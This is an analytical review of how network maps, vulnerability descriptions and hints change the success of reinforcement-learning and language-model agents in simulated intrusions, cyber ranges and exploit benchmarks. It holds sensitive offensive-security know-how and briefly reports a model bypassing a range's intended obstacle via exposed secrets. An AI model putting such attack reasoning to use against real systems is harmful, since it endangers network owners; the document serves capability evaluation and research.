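On the network of twelve machines, an attacker that chose at random among the four machines in a stage and forgot its failures would need four attempts per stage on average, and the whole attack would cost 120. It would cost 75 for an attacker that remembered its failures and 30 for one with full knowledge. In this case, remembering failures saves 45, as much as full knowledge saves an attacker that already remembers them.

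Simon and colleagues compared five agents with different kinds of memory. All five used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning method that limits how much any single update can change the agent's behaviour.

- The basic agent saw only the latest observation.
- The second saw the last few observations side by side.
- The third kept a running record of everything it had found, which it saw together with the latest observation.
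- The fourth used an LSTM, a neural network that carries a compressed memory from step to step.
- The fifth used a version of the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to look back over earlier observations.

The agent with the running record converged after about a million training steps, while the transformer needed two million and the other three four million. The running record also led to the highest rewards. It is the simplest way to remember a static network, because recorded facts stay true and the record approaches the full state as the agent explores. Simon and colleagues warn that it could break down on networks that change during the attack, where old entries become false.

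After training, the agents with the running record, the recent observations and the transformer each took about 15 to 20 steps to gain complete control of both sensitive machines. The LSTM agent took almost twice as many. The three faster agents had learned different ways of attacking. The one with the running record scanned first and then chose a matching exploit. The transformer agent tried one exploit after another without scanning. The agent with recent observations also tried exploits in sequence to get into a machine, but then used what it had found to choose how to raise its access there.

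The simulator's penalties for each action help explain why an agent could do so well without scanning. With two operating systems and two services, there are four possible exploits for each machine. If exactly one works, and we ignore the 10% chance that a correct exploit fails, trying them in turn takes 2.5 steps on average and loses 7.5 points, at 3 points per exploit. Scanning for the operating system and the service and then using the right exploit takes three steps and loses 5 points. The agent that doesn't scan therefore finishes slightly sooner on average and loses only 2.5 more points per machine, which is very little when each sensitive machine is worth 100. With fifty possible exploits, trying them in turn would take 25.5 steps on average, and scanning would be much more attractive.

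Generating new networks also doesn't remove all prior knowledge, because the agent can learn patterns in how the generator builds them. StochNASim puts at most five ordinary machines in a subnet, so the seventh machine in a network always has the same position, last in its subnet, and an eighth machine starts another subnet. Four of the five agents earned their highest average rewards on networks of seven machines, and Simon and colleagues think the agents had learned to prioritize the seventh machine.

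In planning terms, such an agent has learned an accurate initial belief. If it trained on random versions of the twelve-machine network, it would learn that there are three stages of four machines with one flaw in each. Its total by guessing would then be 75, compared with 180 for an attacker with no map, even though it had never seen a map.

### Networks of up to forty machines

In *NASimJax*, a larger follow-up, Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the simulator to run on graphics processors, making it up to 80 times faster than NASim. They could then train agents on generated networks of 16, 26 and 40 machines, whose operating systems, services and processes are hidden at the start. They kept the running record from the earlier work.

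Their agents also receive help through the list of permitted actions. The simulator blocks attacks on machines that the agent has not discovered or cannot reach, so the list doesn't give away addresses as NASim does. But the simulator also blocks exploits that don't match a machine's operating system and service. If it checks this against the machine's true configuration, and not just what the agent has scanned, the permitted actions reveal which exploits fit each machine within reach. The agent would then have little reason to scan for configurations, even though its observations still hide them.

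On networks of 40 machines, the task was too hard for the basic agents even after a billion steps of training. Agents using PPO reached the goal on about 15% of networks, and agents using PQN on about 37%. Simon and colleagues don't consider either a meaningful policy. The agents may have lacked information about the network, or they may have failed to learn how to plan such a long attack. Testing otherwise identical agents that could see the whole state would help to separate these two causes. If the PPO agent still solved only about 15% of the networks, missing information would not be its main problem.

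Another of their experiments shows how much the score can depend on training alone. They trained agents on networks of 26 machines with many connections between subnets, then tested them on new networks with different numbers of connections. All the agents used PPO with an LSTM in addition to the running record, and had the same kind of information about the test networks. Agents that practised on a new random network every time solved about 19% of the test networks. Agents trained with three other methods, which return to networks where the agent still has the most to learn, had success rates above 90%.

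Performance also depended on the practice networks. On networks of 26 and 40 machines, agents trained with few connections between subnets did best, even when the test networks had more connections than any they had practised on. Simon and colleagues think that sparse networks give the agent short, easy attacks to learn from before it faces long ones. An agent can therefore score badly on an unfamiliar network because of how it was trained, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish this from a need for full knowledge of the network.

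### The missing comparison

In another simulation, Zennaro and Erdődi measured the value of one kind of prior knowledge in reinforcement learning. Agents attacked a server with four ports, five possible services and several kinds of flaw. Some agents first received examples of successful attacks, like those a human expert might carry out, and then trained for 100 episodes. An agent without examples needed almost 2,000 episodes to match one that had seen 100 examples, and all 100,000 episodes of its training to match one that had seen 500.

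This is a large effect, but the examples show how to attack servers of this kind, not where the flaw is on the server that the agent is about to attack. An expert could supply them without having seen that server, so the experiment measures the value of skill. A map or a vulnerability list gives the agent facts about one network, which could be worth a lot or very little to an agent that already has the skill.

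NASim's two modes seem well suited to measuring the value of such facts. A researcher could train one agent in each mode, generating new networks throughout training, and compare the agents' scores on networks that neither had seen. None of the experiments described here makes that comparison. The closest is the one with fixed and regenerated networks, but there the knowledge came from memorisation and the two groups earned their rewards on different networks.

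Such a comparison would also depend on when training stopped. An agent that sees the whole state has an easier task to learn, so it could be far ahead early in training and only slightly ahead at the end. Memory had a similar effect in StochNASim. The agent with the running record had converged after a million steps. The agent that saw only its last few observations needed four million, but by then its attacks were almost as short.

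## How much does a vulnerability list raise a language-model agent's score?

Researchers have tested the same language-model agent with and without information about a flaw in the target, a comparison missing from the simulators. Most of these tests involve attacks on a single program or machine. The difference in score ranges from almost nothing to 80 percentage points, depending on the model, the flaws and what the researchers count as a success.

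### One-day and zero-day settings

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. A one-day is a public flaw that remains on some systems because their owners haven't installed the patch. Many public flaws are listed in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue with a number and a short description, which usually explains what is wrong without giving the steps of an attack.

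Testers also use "one-day" and "zero-day" to describe what the agent is told. The tester gives the agent a published description of the flaw in the one-day setting and withholds it in the zero-day setting. Both settings usually use the same flaw, which is old and already public, so a good zero-day score doesn't prove that the agent can find flaws nobody knows about.

For a single machine, the description works like a vulnerability list with one entry and some explanation. A real intruder can scan for a program's version and look it up in the CVE catalogue. The one-day setting spares the agent this work, while the zero-day setting leaves it with less information than a real intruder has if it can't access the catalogue.

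### Five tests

The largest effect comes from an early test in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), which used 15 flaws in open-source software. The GPT-4 agent had a browser, a terminal, web search and a tool for running code, and a flaw counted as exploited if any of five attempts succeeded. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when given descriptions of them, but only one (7%) without the descriptions. Nine other models exploited none, even with the descriptions.

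*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect on 40 critical flaws in web applications. The study ran GPT-4o in three agent programs, with five attempts of up to 30 steps at each flaw. The paper's introduction gives 13% as the best one-day score, but its results section gives 13% for the zero-day setting and 25% for the one-day setting. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which lists published CVE-Bench results, gives 10% for zero-day and 12.5% for one-day. The best score was therefore higher by either one flaw in 40 or about five when agents were given the descriptions. Each figure is the best score among the three agents, and a different agent may have been best in each setting.

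*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards to the people who reported them. In the Detect task, the agent gets a system's code and must find and exploit any of the system's listed flaws. In the Exploit task, it gets the details of one flaw. With up to three attempts, OpenAI's o3 model, running in the coding agent Codex CLI, scored 12.5% on Detect and 47.5% on Exploit. But the Exploit task also supplies the program that checks for success and any facts the attack needs, such as the identifier of the record to delete, so some of the 35-point difference may come from knowing exactly what to achieve.

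The other agents scored at most 12.5% on Detect and between 32.5% and 67.5% on Exploit. The effect was therefore at least 20 points for the weakest agent on Exploit and at least 55 for the strongest. Zhang and colleagues also tested intermediate amounts of information, such as naming only the general category of weakness, and found that scores rose as the agent received more.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, made a much larger test from 1,507 past flaws in 188 open-source projects. The agent gets the source code and has to write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the patched one. There are four levels of information:

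- Level 0 gives only the code.
- Level 1, the standard test, adds a short description of the flaw.
- Level 2 adds a record of where the program was when it crashed.
- Level 3 adds the patch and the patched code.

GPT-4.1, with up to 100 steps per flaw, solved 3.5% of the tasks at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1. It scored even higher at levels 2 and 3.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of the five, comes closest to testing a vulnerability list. It tests agents on 110 flaws placed in 15 web applications. At the lowest hint level, the agent gets only an application's address. At the next, it learns which pages contain flaws, and at the highest, it also learns each flaw's type. GPT-5.5 in Codex solved 16.1% of these tasks without hints and 33.0% with more concrete hints.

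| Test | Flaws | Model | Budget | Without information | With information | Effect (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 15 | GPT-4 | 5 attempts | 7% | 87% | 80 | 13 |
| Zhu and colleagues, on the lower figures | 40 | GPT-4o | 5 attempts of 30 steps | 10% | 12.5% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 40 | o3 | 3 attempts | 12.5% | 47.5% | 35 | 3.8 |
| Wang and colleagues, levels 0 and 1 | 1,507 | GPT-4.1 | 100 steps | 3.5% | 9.4% | 5.9 | 2.7 |
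| Liu and colleagues, web tasks | 110 | GPT-5.5 | Same step limit, 3 runs | 16.1% | 33.0% | 16.9 | 2.0 |

In the last two rows, the effect is almost three times as large in *AgentCyberRange* as in *CyberGym* when measured in percentage points, but smaller when measured as a ratio.

### Finding the flaw and exploiting it

A description saves the agent from searching for the flaw, but the agent still has to make an exploit work. Fang and colleagues conclude that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it, but that difference doesn't fully explain their figures. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. Since it exploited 13 of the 15 with the descriptions, it might have been expected to exploit about four of the five.

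The description may help GPT-4 exploit a flaw as well as find it, but the shortfall could also come from how successes were counted. GPT-4 had five attempts to identify each flaw. If only one attempt succeeded, it had only one chance to exploit that flaw. Even with the description, single attempts succeeded only 40% of the time, which would mean two exploits from five identified flaws, not much better than the one GPT-4 managed.

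The agent also searched badly. It took about as many actions without the descriptions as with them, and typically picked one type of attack and tried variations of it without going back to consider others. The same research group later built teams of GPT-4 agents, with each agent specialising in one type of attack. According to *xOffense* (2025), these teams exploited up to 42% of 14 web flaws in the zero-day setting within five attempts. The two scores are not directly comparable because the tests used different flaws, but a better-organised search would probably have reduced the 80-point effect.

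Exploitation remains difficult even for agents that know where to look. In *AgentCyberRange*, GPT-5.5 failed on two thirds of the tasks even with the hints. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of penetration-testing agents on a set of challenges, one of which involved a flaw from the CVE catalogue. In about 57% of the runs on that challenge, the agent identified the right catalogue entry without a vulnerability list but couldn't build a working exploit, so a list would have added nothing it didn't already know.

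*CyberGym* measures only part of this difficulty because it counts a crash as success. A crash proves that the flaw exists, but an intruder usually wants to take control of the machine. *ExploitGym* (2026) treats exploitation as a separate skill and tests it on 898 cases.

### When any flaw will do

In *CVE-Bench*, one of the agents, a general-purpose program called AutoGPT, exploited more applications over five attempts without a description of the vulnerability (the zero-day setting) than with one (the one-day setting). Zhu and colleagues read its logs and found that, without a description, it sometimes came across easier flaws than the one described. Exploiting these flaws could still count as success, because the test accepts any of eight kinds of damage, whichever flaw the agent uses to cause it. A description can therefore draw an agent away from an easier flaw.

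*CyberGym* has the opposite rule. At level 0, the agent may look for any flaw, but it scores only if its input crashes the old version and not the patched one. It gets no credit for finding a different flaw that is still present in the patched version. The level 1 description therefore shows the agent both where to look and which flaw counts. Only the first would help an intruder, who can use any flaw that works.

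An agent can miss most of the flaws on a tester's list and still find many others. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) had several models search a December 2025 version of the Windows kernel without descriptions of the flaws. In the main evaluation, they found 58 of the 228 flaws that Microsoft went on to fix by September 2026. Across the experiments, models also found 125 distinct defects that still crashed the September version, none of which would count in a score based only on the 228 known flaws.

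The effect of a description therefore depends on the scoring rule. If only the listed flaw counts, withholding the description hinders the agent more than it would hinder an intruder. If any flaw counts, the description raises the agent's score less and can even lower it.

### Other explanations for the difference

Some of these tests included so few flaws that chance could account for part of the result. If GPT-4 had exploited one more flaw without its description, the ratio in Fang and colleagues' test would have fallen from 13 to 6.5. The difference in percentage points would have fallen only from 80 to 73, so it is the more reliable measure here. It is fairly certain that the descriptions helped GPT-4 a great deal on these 15 flaws, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The lower figures for *CVE-Bench* differ by a single flaw, which is too little to show that the descriptions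 helped at all.

Descriptions also vary in how much of the solution they contain. Those in *CVE-Bench* are often brief and general, and Zhu and colleagues say that agents still had to explore several options to understand the flaw, which may partly explain the small effect. In *CyberGym*, a language model wrote the descriptions from the developers' notes on each fix, and the researchers removed cases in which the notes didn't give enough information, such as the flaw's approximate location and cause. One description names the faulty function and the condition that triggers the crash, so the agent could start by searching the code for that function.

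Researchers disagree about how much help is realistic. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) calls level 1 of *CyberGym* the most realistic and objects that levels 2 and 3 "leak parts of the solution". Wang and colleagues defend level 3 as a realistic one-day setting, because attackers routinely study patches to work out what they fixed. Both positions are reasonable, since level 1 resembles the situation of a developer with a bug report and level 3 that of an intruder who reads an open-source project's latest fix before other people have installed it. Testing an intruder's abilities only at level 1 could therefore underestimate what public information makes possible.

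### Flaws that the model remembers

Withholding a description may make little difference if the description was in the model's training data. The agent would then have the information in both settings, and the measured effect would be too small. A description might also prompt a model to draw on training data about a flaw that it would not otherwise have used, which would make the effect larger.

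Researchers check for this by separating the flaws published before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, from those published after it. In Fang and colleagues' test, 11 of the 15 flaws came after GPT-4's cutoff, and GPT-4 exploited nine of these (82%) when given the descriptions. Its high score therefore didn't depend on having seen the flaws before. They also report that GPT-4 identified 55.6% of the newer flaws without the descriptions, but this can't be right, because no whole number of flaws out of 11 gives that percentage. The nearest, six, is more than the five it identified in the whole set. The figure matches five out of nine, so they may have divided by the wrong number.

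*CyberGym* allows a better check, because 142 of its flaws became public after GPT-4.1's cutoff. At level 0, where it had only the code, GPT-4.1 solved five of these (3.5%), the same rate as for the whole set, so there is no sign that it was recalling older flaws. At level 1, it solved eight of the 142 (5.6%), compared with 9.7% of the older flaws. The description added about two percentage points for the newer flaws and about six for the older ones. This gap would be expected if descriptions sometimes helped the model recall older flaws, but the numbers are small, and Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference at level 1 between older and newer flaws for any of four models.

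This check becomes impossible as models get newer. All the flaws in *CyberGym* were public by April 2025, and those in *CVE-Bench* date from May and June 2024. Training data from 2026 could include descriptions of all of them. The Windows test reduces the problem by using flaws that were fixed only in 2026, though it would need new flaws for each generation of models.

### Lists that mislead

The information an agent receives can also be wrong. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked all 1,507 *CyberGym* tasks and judged that 338 (22.4%) had inconsistent materials. In 110 tasks, the description and the patch both concerned a different flaw from the one in the original crash report. These 110 tasks show what happens when an agent gets a false entry in a vulnerability list.

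Ding and Wu ran GLM-5.3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on every task at level 1. It passed 90.0% of the tasks with no inconsistency, but only 63.6% of the 110 with the wrong description. The actual difference is larger, because some inputs passed by triggering another flaw that the newer version of the program also fixed. Without the passes that Ding and Wu attributed to another flaw, the agent triggered the intended one in at most 87% of the tasks with no inconsistency and at most 38% of those with the wrong description.

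The agent had little chance of noticing the error. It could check whether its inputs crashed the vulnerable version, but a crash from the wrong flaw looks like success. An intruder with a wrong list would often find out sooner, when the exploit failed to give it control.

The misdescribed tasks may be harder for other reasons, and a language model made many of the judgements about which flaw an input had triggered, which Ding and Wu say still need independent checking. But the difference is so large that the wrong descriptions probably account for some of it.

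General reference material can mislead an agent too. Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge bases from six penetration-testing agents, and three improved significantly, one from 42 to 57 points. In the logs, the agents had often retrieved material that didn't match the target and then followed it in the wrong direction. The knowledge bases helped reliably only when they held tested attack scripts for specific known flaws.

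### Does the effect shrink as models improve?

A vulnerability list can't raise an agent's score by more than the score the agent gets with the list, or by more than the gap between its score without the list and the maximum. The effect must therefore be small for a model that fails with or without the list and for one that succeeds with or without it, and can be large only for models in between. As models improve, the effect on a given test could first grow and then shrink, as it did for the guessing attacker when the limit on attempts rose.

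The five tests used different flaws and gave different kinds of help, so the apparent decline in the gain from help, from 80 points for GPT-4 in 2024 to 17 for GPT-5.5 in 2026, may not be a real trend. GPT-4o, a newer model than GPT-4, managed 25% at best on *CVE-Bench* with descriptions, which suggests that those flaws were harder to exploit. Establishing a trend would require running the same test, with and without help, on several generations of models.

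*CyberEvolver* cites OpenAI's 2026 system card, a safety report, for GPT-5.3-Codex, which gives the model a score of 90% on 34 of the 40 *CVE-Bench* tasks in the zero-day setting, where agents get no description of the flaw. If that score is sound, descriptions could add at most ten points on those tasks. The original agents scored around 10% without descriptions, so descriptions could have added about 90 points for them. But the two tests were run under different conditions. By the time of the newer one, researchers had found and fixed problems in the benchmark's scoring, and the flaws had been public for well over a year. The newer test also left out six tasks.

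The best level 1 score in *CyberGym* was 22.0%, for GPT-5 on a sample of 300 tasks. GLM-5.3 reached 85.3% in Ding and Wu's run, with four hours per task and no step limit. It scored 80.6% in a separate evaluation in *Feyospace-v1* (2026), where Kimi K3 scored 82.9%. There seems to be no published level 0 score for these models, so the effect of the description could be anything from zero to about 85 points. Running GLM-5.3 again at level 0 would narrow this range, but the level 0 scoring problem would remain and the model has probably seen the flaws.

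Information probably makes little difference now on older web tests, but it still makes a clear difference on harder targets. The hints in *AgentCyberRange* doubled a 2026 model's score. In the Windows test, models working without descriptions missed three quarters of the known flaws.

### From one program to a network

None of these scores can be applied to a whole network, even with the same agent and list, because the tester had already chosen the target machine. On a network, a vulnerability list also shows the attacker which machines to skip. A test on one machine can't measure how much skipping them saves, and in the twelve-machine calculation that saving depended heavily on whether the attacker had the map.

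The effect of hints also depends on how many stages an attack has. Suppose an agent has to exploit three machines in a row, with the same chance of success on each, and one failure ends the attack. With the *AgentCyberRange* rates of 16.1% and 33.0%, it would complete the attack 0.4% of the time without hints and 3.6% with them. The gain from hints would shrink from 17 percentage points to about 3, while the ratio between the two success rates would grow from 2 to almost 9. For a stronger agent that succeeded on each machine 90% of the time without hints and 95% with them, the gain would grow from 5 points to 13. Real networks may not fit these assumptions, since an agent may have other ways in, and a password from one machine may open the next.

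Attacking a network also requires skills that a single target hardly tests, such as remembering what the agent found several steps ago. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* reports that five existing systems running GPT-5 solved 40% to 49% of 104 single web challenges, but took over only one or two of the five machines in a Windows network. In some failed runs, the agents lost track of passwords they had found earlier, which a vulnerability list would not have supplied.

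## How much does a network map or a route raise the score in networks of many machines?

A cyber range is a practice network built for attacks. It tests whether an agent can find the next machine, which tests on a single program leave out. In 2025, OpenAI ran the same models on the same ranges with different briefings, and the results are the most direct evidence of how much a route helps a language-model agent.

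### A goal, a plan or part of the solution

OpenAI introduced two ranges in April 2025, in the system card for its models o3 and o4-mini. The larger one imitates a small online retailer. It has a Linux machine where the agent starts, a Windows machine, a build server that assembles the company's software, a web shop, and a cloud storage container with the data the agent has to steal. In the intended attack, the agent gets the shop's administrator password from the build server, which requires no login. It then uses the password and a documented type of flaw to run its own commands on the shop's server, where it finds the credentials for the cloud storage.

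The smaller range has two machines. A password left on one gives access to the other, where the agent has to exploit a flaw to gain full control.

OpenAI tested each range with three briefings:

- **Normal.** The agent gets the goal and a key for logging in to its first machine.
- **With hints.** The agent gets a rough plan for reaching the goal.
- **With solver code.** The agent gets part of the code that carries out the attack.

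Even the normal briefing includes a credential and a position inside the network, so it represents an intruder who has already got in. It doesn't include a map, addresses or a list of vulnerabilities.

For each briefing, OpenAI ran 30 attempts on the retailer range and 16 on the smaller one. No model completed either range with the normal briefing or with hints. With the solver code, o3 and o4-mini each completed both ranges in a large share of attempts.

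The plan did not increase the number of completed attacks, but OpenAI also recorded how far each attempt got. The *ChatGPT agent* system card, from July 2025, repeats the three briefings and describes this progress in more detail. With the normal briefing, models on the retailer range found the build server and the web server, but only occasionally the shop's username and password. With hints, they reliably found the login page and the password but failed to find a way to run commands on the server, so the plan helped them until they needed a working exploit.

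On the smaller range, o4-mini reached every recorded milestone without hints and failed only at the final exploit. A map or a route could hardly have helped, because the model had already found the path on its own.

A useful plan can leave the final score at zero if the agent cannot carry out the decisive exploit. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent reaches that exploit in 10% of attempts without a plan and in 90% with one. If it can never carry out the exploit, it completes no attacks either way. If it can carry out the exploit half the time, it completes 5% of attacks without the plan and 45% with it. The same plan then raises the score by 40 percentage points instead of 0, because the agent has become better at carrying out the exploit.

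The solver code gives the agent information about the network and also does some of the agent's work. Even so, OpenAI found that some older models did not always read the code correctly and struggled on the retailer range with it. On the smaller range, o1 and o3-mini succeeded with the code. The calculations for ideal attackers assume that the attacker makes the best use of whatever it knows, which these models clearly did not do.

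### Five ranges, scored in two ways

For the *GPT-5* system card in August 2025, OpenAI added three ranges, for a total of five, and ran 30 attempts on each. It dropped the solver code because the ranges had become too easy with it, but still compared the normal briefing with hints. In the table, a range counts as completed if the model succeeded in at least one attempt.

| Model | Ranges completed, normal briefing | Ranges completed with hints |
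|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The mini model was the first to complete the retailer range, although it needed hints. It did better than the full model, and OpenAI thinks this is because the full model's runs were typically shorter.

The number of completed ranges doesn't show how often each model succeeded. The mini model completed the two-machine range in only two of 30 attempts with the normal briefing, but completed it consistently when given hints. Most of the other successes with hints came in only a small share of attempts.

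OpenAI's main scores make the effect of hints difficult to see, because they measure the two briefings differently. The score for the normal briefing is the estimated chance that at least one of twelve attempts succeeds, while the score with hints is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. By the usual formula, two successes in 30 attempts give a twelve-attempt score of about 65%. With hints, the model would need about 20 successes in 30 attempts to get the same score, so the two scores could look equal even if hints raised the success rate tenfold.

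Rare successes also make the counts unreliable. ChatGPT agent failed all 16 attempts at the two-machine range in July, then succeeded once in 30 attempts in August. OpenAI attributes the difference to the larger number of attempts. An agent that succeeds once in 30 attempts on average would fail 16 in a row more than half the time. GPT-5-thinking's rise from no ranges to two may therefore be partly due to luck, but the mini model's results are harder to explain by luck.

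### After OpenAI stopped reporting hints

In September 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* reported significant improvement on the ranges for GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, but gave no range scores. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card, published in November, covered nine ranges. It gave one result per model and range, based on 16 attempts, with no separate results for hints.

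The November tests probably used the normal briefing, because GPT-5 failed four ranges, including two that GPT-5-thinking had sometimes completed with hints in August. This isn't conclusive, since a model that rarely succeeds could also fail 16 attempts by chance.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max completed six of the nine ranges, including the online retailer. In April, models had failed the retailer range with or without a plan. In August, one model completed it, but only with a plan. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had no hints, a model could complete it without a plan by November. The plan's effect on whether a model ever completed the range would then have risen from zero and returned to zero within seven months, as expected when models improve on a fixed test.

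However, this measure can hide a large remaining effect, because a model that succeeds once in 16 attempts without a plan and every time with a plan would pass under both briefings.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card (February 2026) covers 15 ranges, of which the model completed 12. The card describes one more comparison of briefings, on a range where the agent has to analyse a modified program and exploit the server that runs it. Earlier models succeeded only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses that the exploit needed, while GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without them. The addresses are details of the exploit, so this comparison doesn't show how much a map or a route helps.

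On another range, OpenAI had intended to give the agent web access because the attack relied on a flaw published in 2025. GPT-5.3-Codex found the flaw without it by testing how the service responded. In this case, the model's own exploration could replace an entry in a vulnerability list.

The model also found routes that OpenAI hadn't planned. On two ranges, it discovered that a logging service exposed secrets and used them to get around the intended obstacle. OpenAI then closed this route. A designer's plan may therefore be incomplete, and an agent that follows it could miss an easier way in.

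### Ranges with more steps

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a longer range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step intrusion into a company's network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in two of ten attempts. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done so before. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, no model had yet completed the institute's other range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Both models got stuck on the ordinary computer network before reaching the control system.

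Two successes in ten could show that the agent can discover a network or mainly that it can carry out attacks, depending on what the institute told it beforehand. To measure how much that information affects the score, the institute would also need to test the agent with a different briefing and compare the success rates.

Even a small hint could matter a lot in such a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and one failure ended the attack, a hint that raised the success rate per step from 95% to 98% would increase the chance of completing the attack from about 19% to 52%.

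Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, ran a smaller test with a clearer briefing for OpenAI's GPT-5 card. The network had four machines, and the company told the agent which one held the secret, but not how that machine communicated with the others. GPT-5-thinking attacked the machine directly and failed. It then scanned the network, found a file server, and learned from the server's logs how to reach its target indirectly.

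Irregular's later results show that tests from different dates are hard to compare. In the August 2025 tests, GPT-5-thinking had 50 turns per challenge and averaged 49% on network challenges. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 86%, but it had up to 1,000 turns and could search the web. The extra turns alone could have made prior knowledge of the network less important, because the model had more opportunity to explore.

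GPT-5.3-Codex nevertheless solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in CyScenarioBench, another of the company's tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that a later OpenAI model scored 7 out of 11.

### The cost of finding machines

OpenAI's original ranges have only a few machines, so an agent can scan them all quickly. *When Do Decision Models Help LLM-Driven Network Discovery?* (Örsdemir, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tests larger networks, using simulations of 10, 100 and 1,000 machines. The agent gets the address range and has ten minutes to find the machines that are switched on, their open ports and the services behind those ports, but it doesn't have to break into anything.

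The simulation includes a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a more capable commercial one. Örsdemir and colleagues measured some of the small model's properties on a test network of 30 containers (isolated environments that act like separate machines). They assumed the commercial model's properties, including that 85% of its proposed scans would be useful. Each model scanned either one machine at a time or a planned batch. The table shows the average share of open ports found.

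| Machines | Small model, one at a time | Small model, batches | Commercial model, one at a time | Commercial model, batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 5.9% | 100% | 52.2% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 91.6% | 5.4% | 100% |

Every agent found all the machines with a quick sweep of the address range, even on the largest network. A list of the machines alone would therefore have saved very little time. Finding the open ports took much longer, so information about what ran on each machine would have been more useful.

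An agent that scanned one machine at a time would have run out of time even if it had made better decisions. When an idealised planner replaced the language model, scanning 1,000 machines took 1,713 seconds, or almost half an hour. Within the ten-minute limit, this planner covered only 387 machines and found 39% of the ports. Scanning in batches solved most of the problem without any prior knowledge of the machines.

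On the largest network, the record of past scans also grew to nearly four times the amount of text the small model could read at once. The simulation assumes that such an overflow reduces the share of useful proposals to a quarter of its usual level.

The networks also contain decoys that appear to have 780 open ports and can delay a detailed scan by five minutes, half the time available. Without a filter to reject bad proposals, the commercial model's batch scans hit this delay in all 20 runs on the networks of 10 and 100 machines. They still found every open port, but a list of the decoys would have saved a lot of time.

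A filter reduced the number of delayed runs to five on the smaller of these networks and one on the larger. This result depends heavily on Örsdemir and colleagues' assumption that the filter would recognise 90% of known decoys.

In this simulation, the only penalty for scanning is the time it takes. An intruder who fears detection may not want to sweep an entire address range, in which case a list of machines would be more useful. The agent can also reach all the machines from the start, so the simulation doesn't test whether it would scan again after a break-in brought new machines within reach.

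### Map, vulnerability list or route?

None of these experiments separates the effect of a network map from that of a vulnerability list. OpenAI's hints for the retailer range, for example, identify the relevant parts of the network and the rough order in which to attack them, so they combine part of a map with a route. They may also reveal where the weaknesses are.

| Test | What the agent received | Comparison available | Information effect |
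|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, and OpenAI, July 2025: two ranges | Goal and login key, a rough plan, or partial solver code | All three briefings | Hints led to more progress but no completed ranges; with code, the newest models completed both |
| OpenAI, August 2025: five ranges | Goal and login key, or a rough plan | Both briefings | GPT-5-thinking rose from 0 to 2 ranges, and the mini model from 1 to 4 |
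| OpenAI, February 2026: program-analysis range | Memory addresses for the exploit, or none | Both, for earlier models | Earlier models succeeded only with the addresses |
| Pattern Labs, in OpenAI's August 2025 card: four machines | Location of the secret | None | Not measured |
| Örsdemir and colleagues: 10 to 1,000 simulated machines | Address range | None | Not measured |

The route was probably the most useful part of the hints on the retailer range. Models found the build server and the web server without help, so a list of machines would have added little. They had more trouble working out what to do with those machines. On a network of 1,000 machines, a map might help much more, because the agent could avoid examining hundreds of irrelevant ones.

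OpenAI acknowledges that its ranges contain fewer distractions than a real network, which makes the best route easier to find. A map may therefore help less on these ranges than it would in a large company's network. How much it helps would also depend on whether the agent had a vulnerability list, as in the twelve-machine calculation.

### Knowing and remembering

A map can raise an agent's score by supplying facts that the agent hasn't discovered. If the map stays in view throughout the attack, it also keeps available facts that the agent would otherwise forget. An agent that is good at finding machines but forgets which ones it has found could therefore still benefit from a map.

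*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* gives some idea of how common forgetting is. The researchers examined records of 200 failed attempts by five systems on web challenges, single machines and a five-machine Windows network. They classified the failures as follows:

| Cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Missing tools or incorrect commands | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
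| Forgetting earlier findings, such as passwords | 18% |
| Pursuing one attack too early, without enough reconnaissance | 16% |
| Continuing reconnaissance without moving on to an attack | 12% |
| Failing to connect successful stages into a complete attack | 12% |

A map or a route would be most likely to help with failures caused by too little or too much reconnaissance, which together account for 28% of the total. A route might also help an agent connect the stages of an attack. The mix of causes depends on the task. On the Windows network, where attacks required five to ten steps, 79% of the failures would have happened even with better tools.

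The researchers then built PentestGPT v2, which stores its findings outside the language model's context (the text the model can process at one time). It also estimates the difficulty of each line of attack and abandons those that look unpromising. It took over four of the five Windows machines, twice as many as the best earlier system. PentestGPT v2 also has better tools, but when the researchers tested its components separately, the planning and memory accounted for the gains on attacks with many steps. So an agent can fail on a network because it lacks a good record or a good plan, even when it could have discovered all the information it needed.

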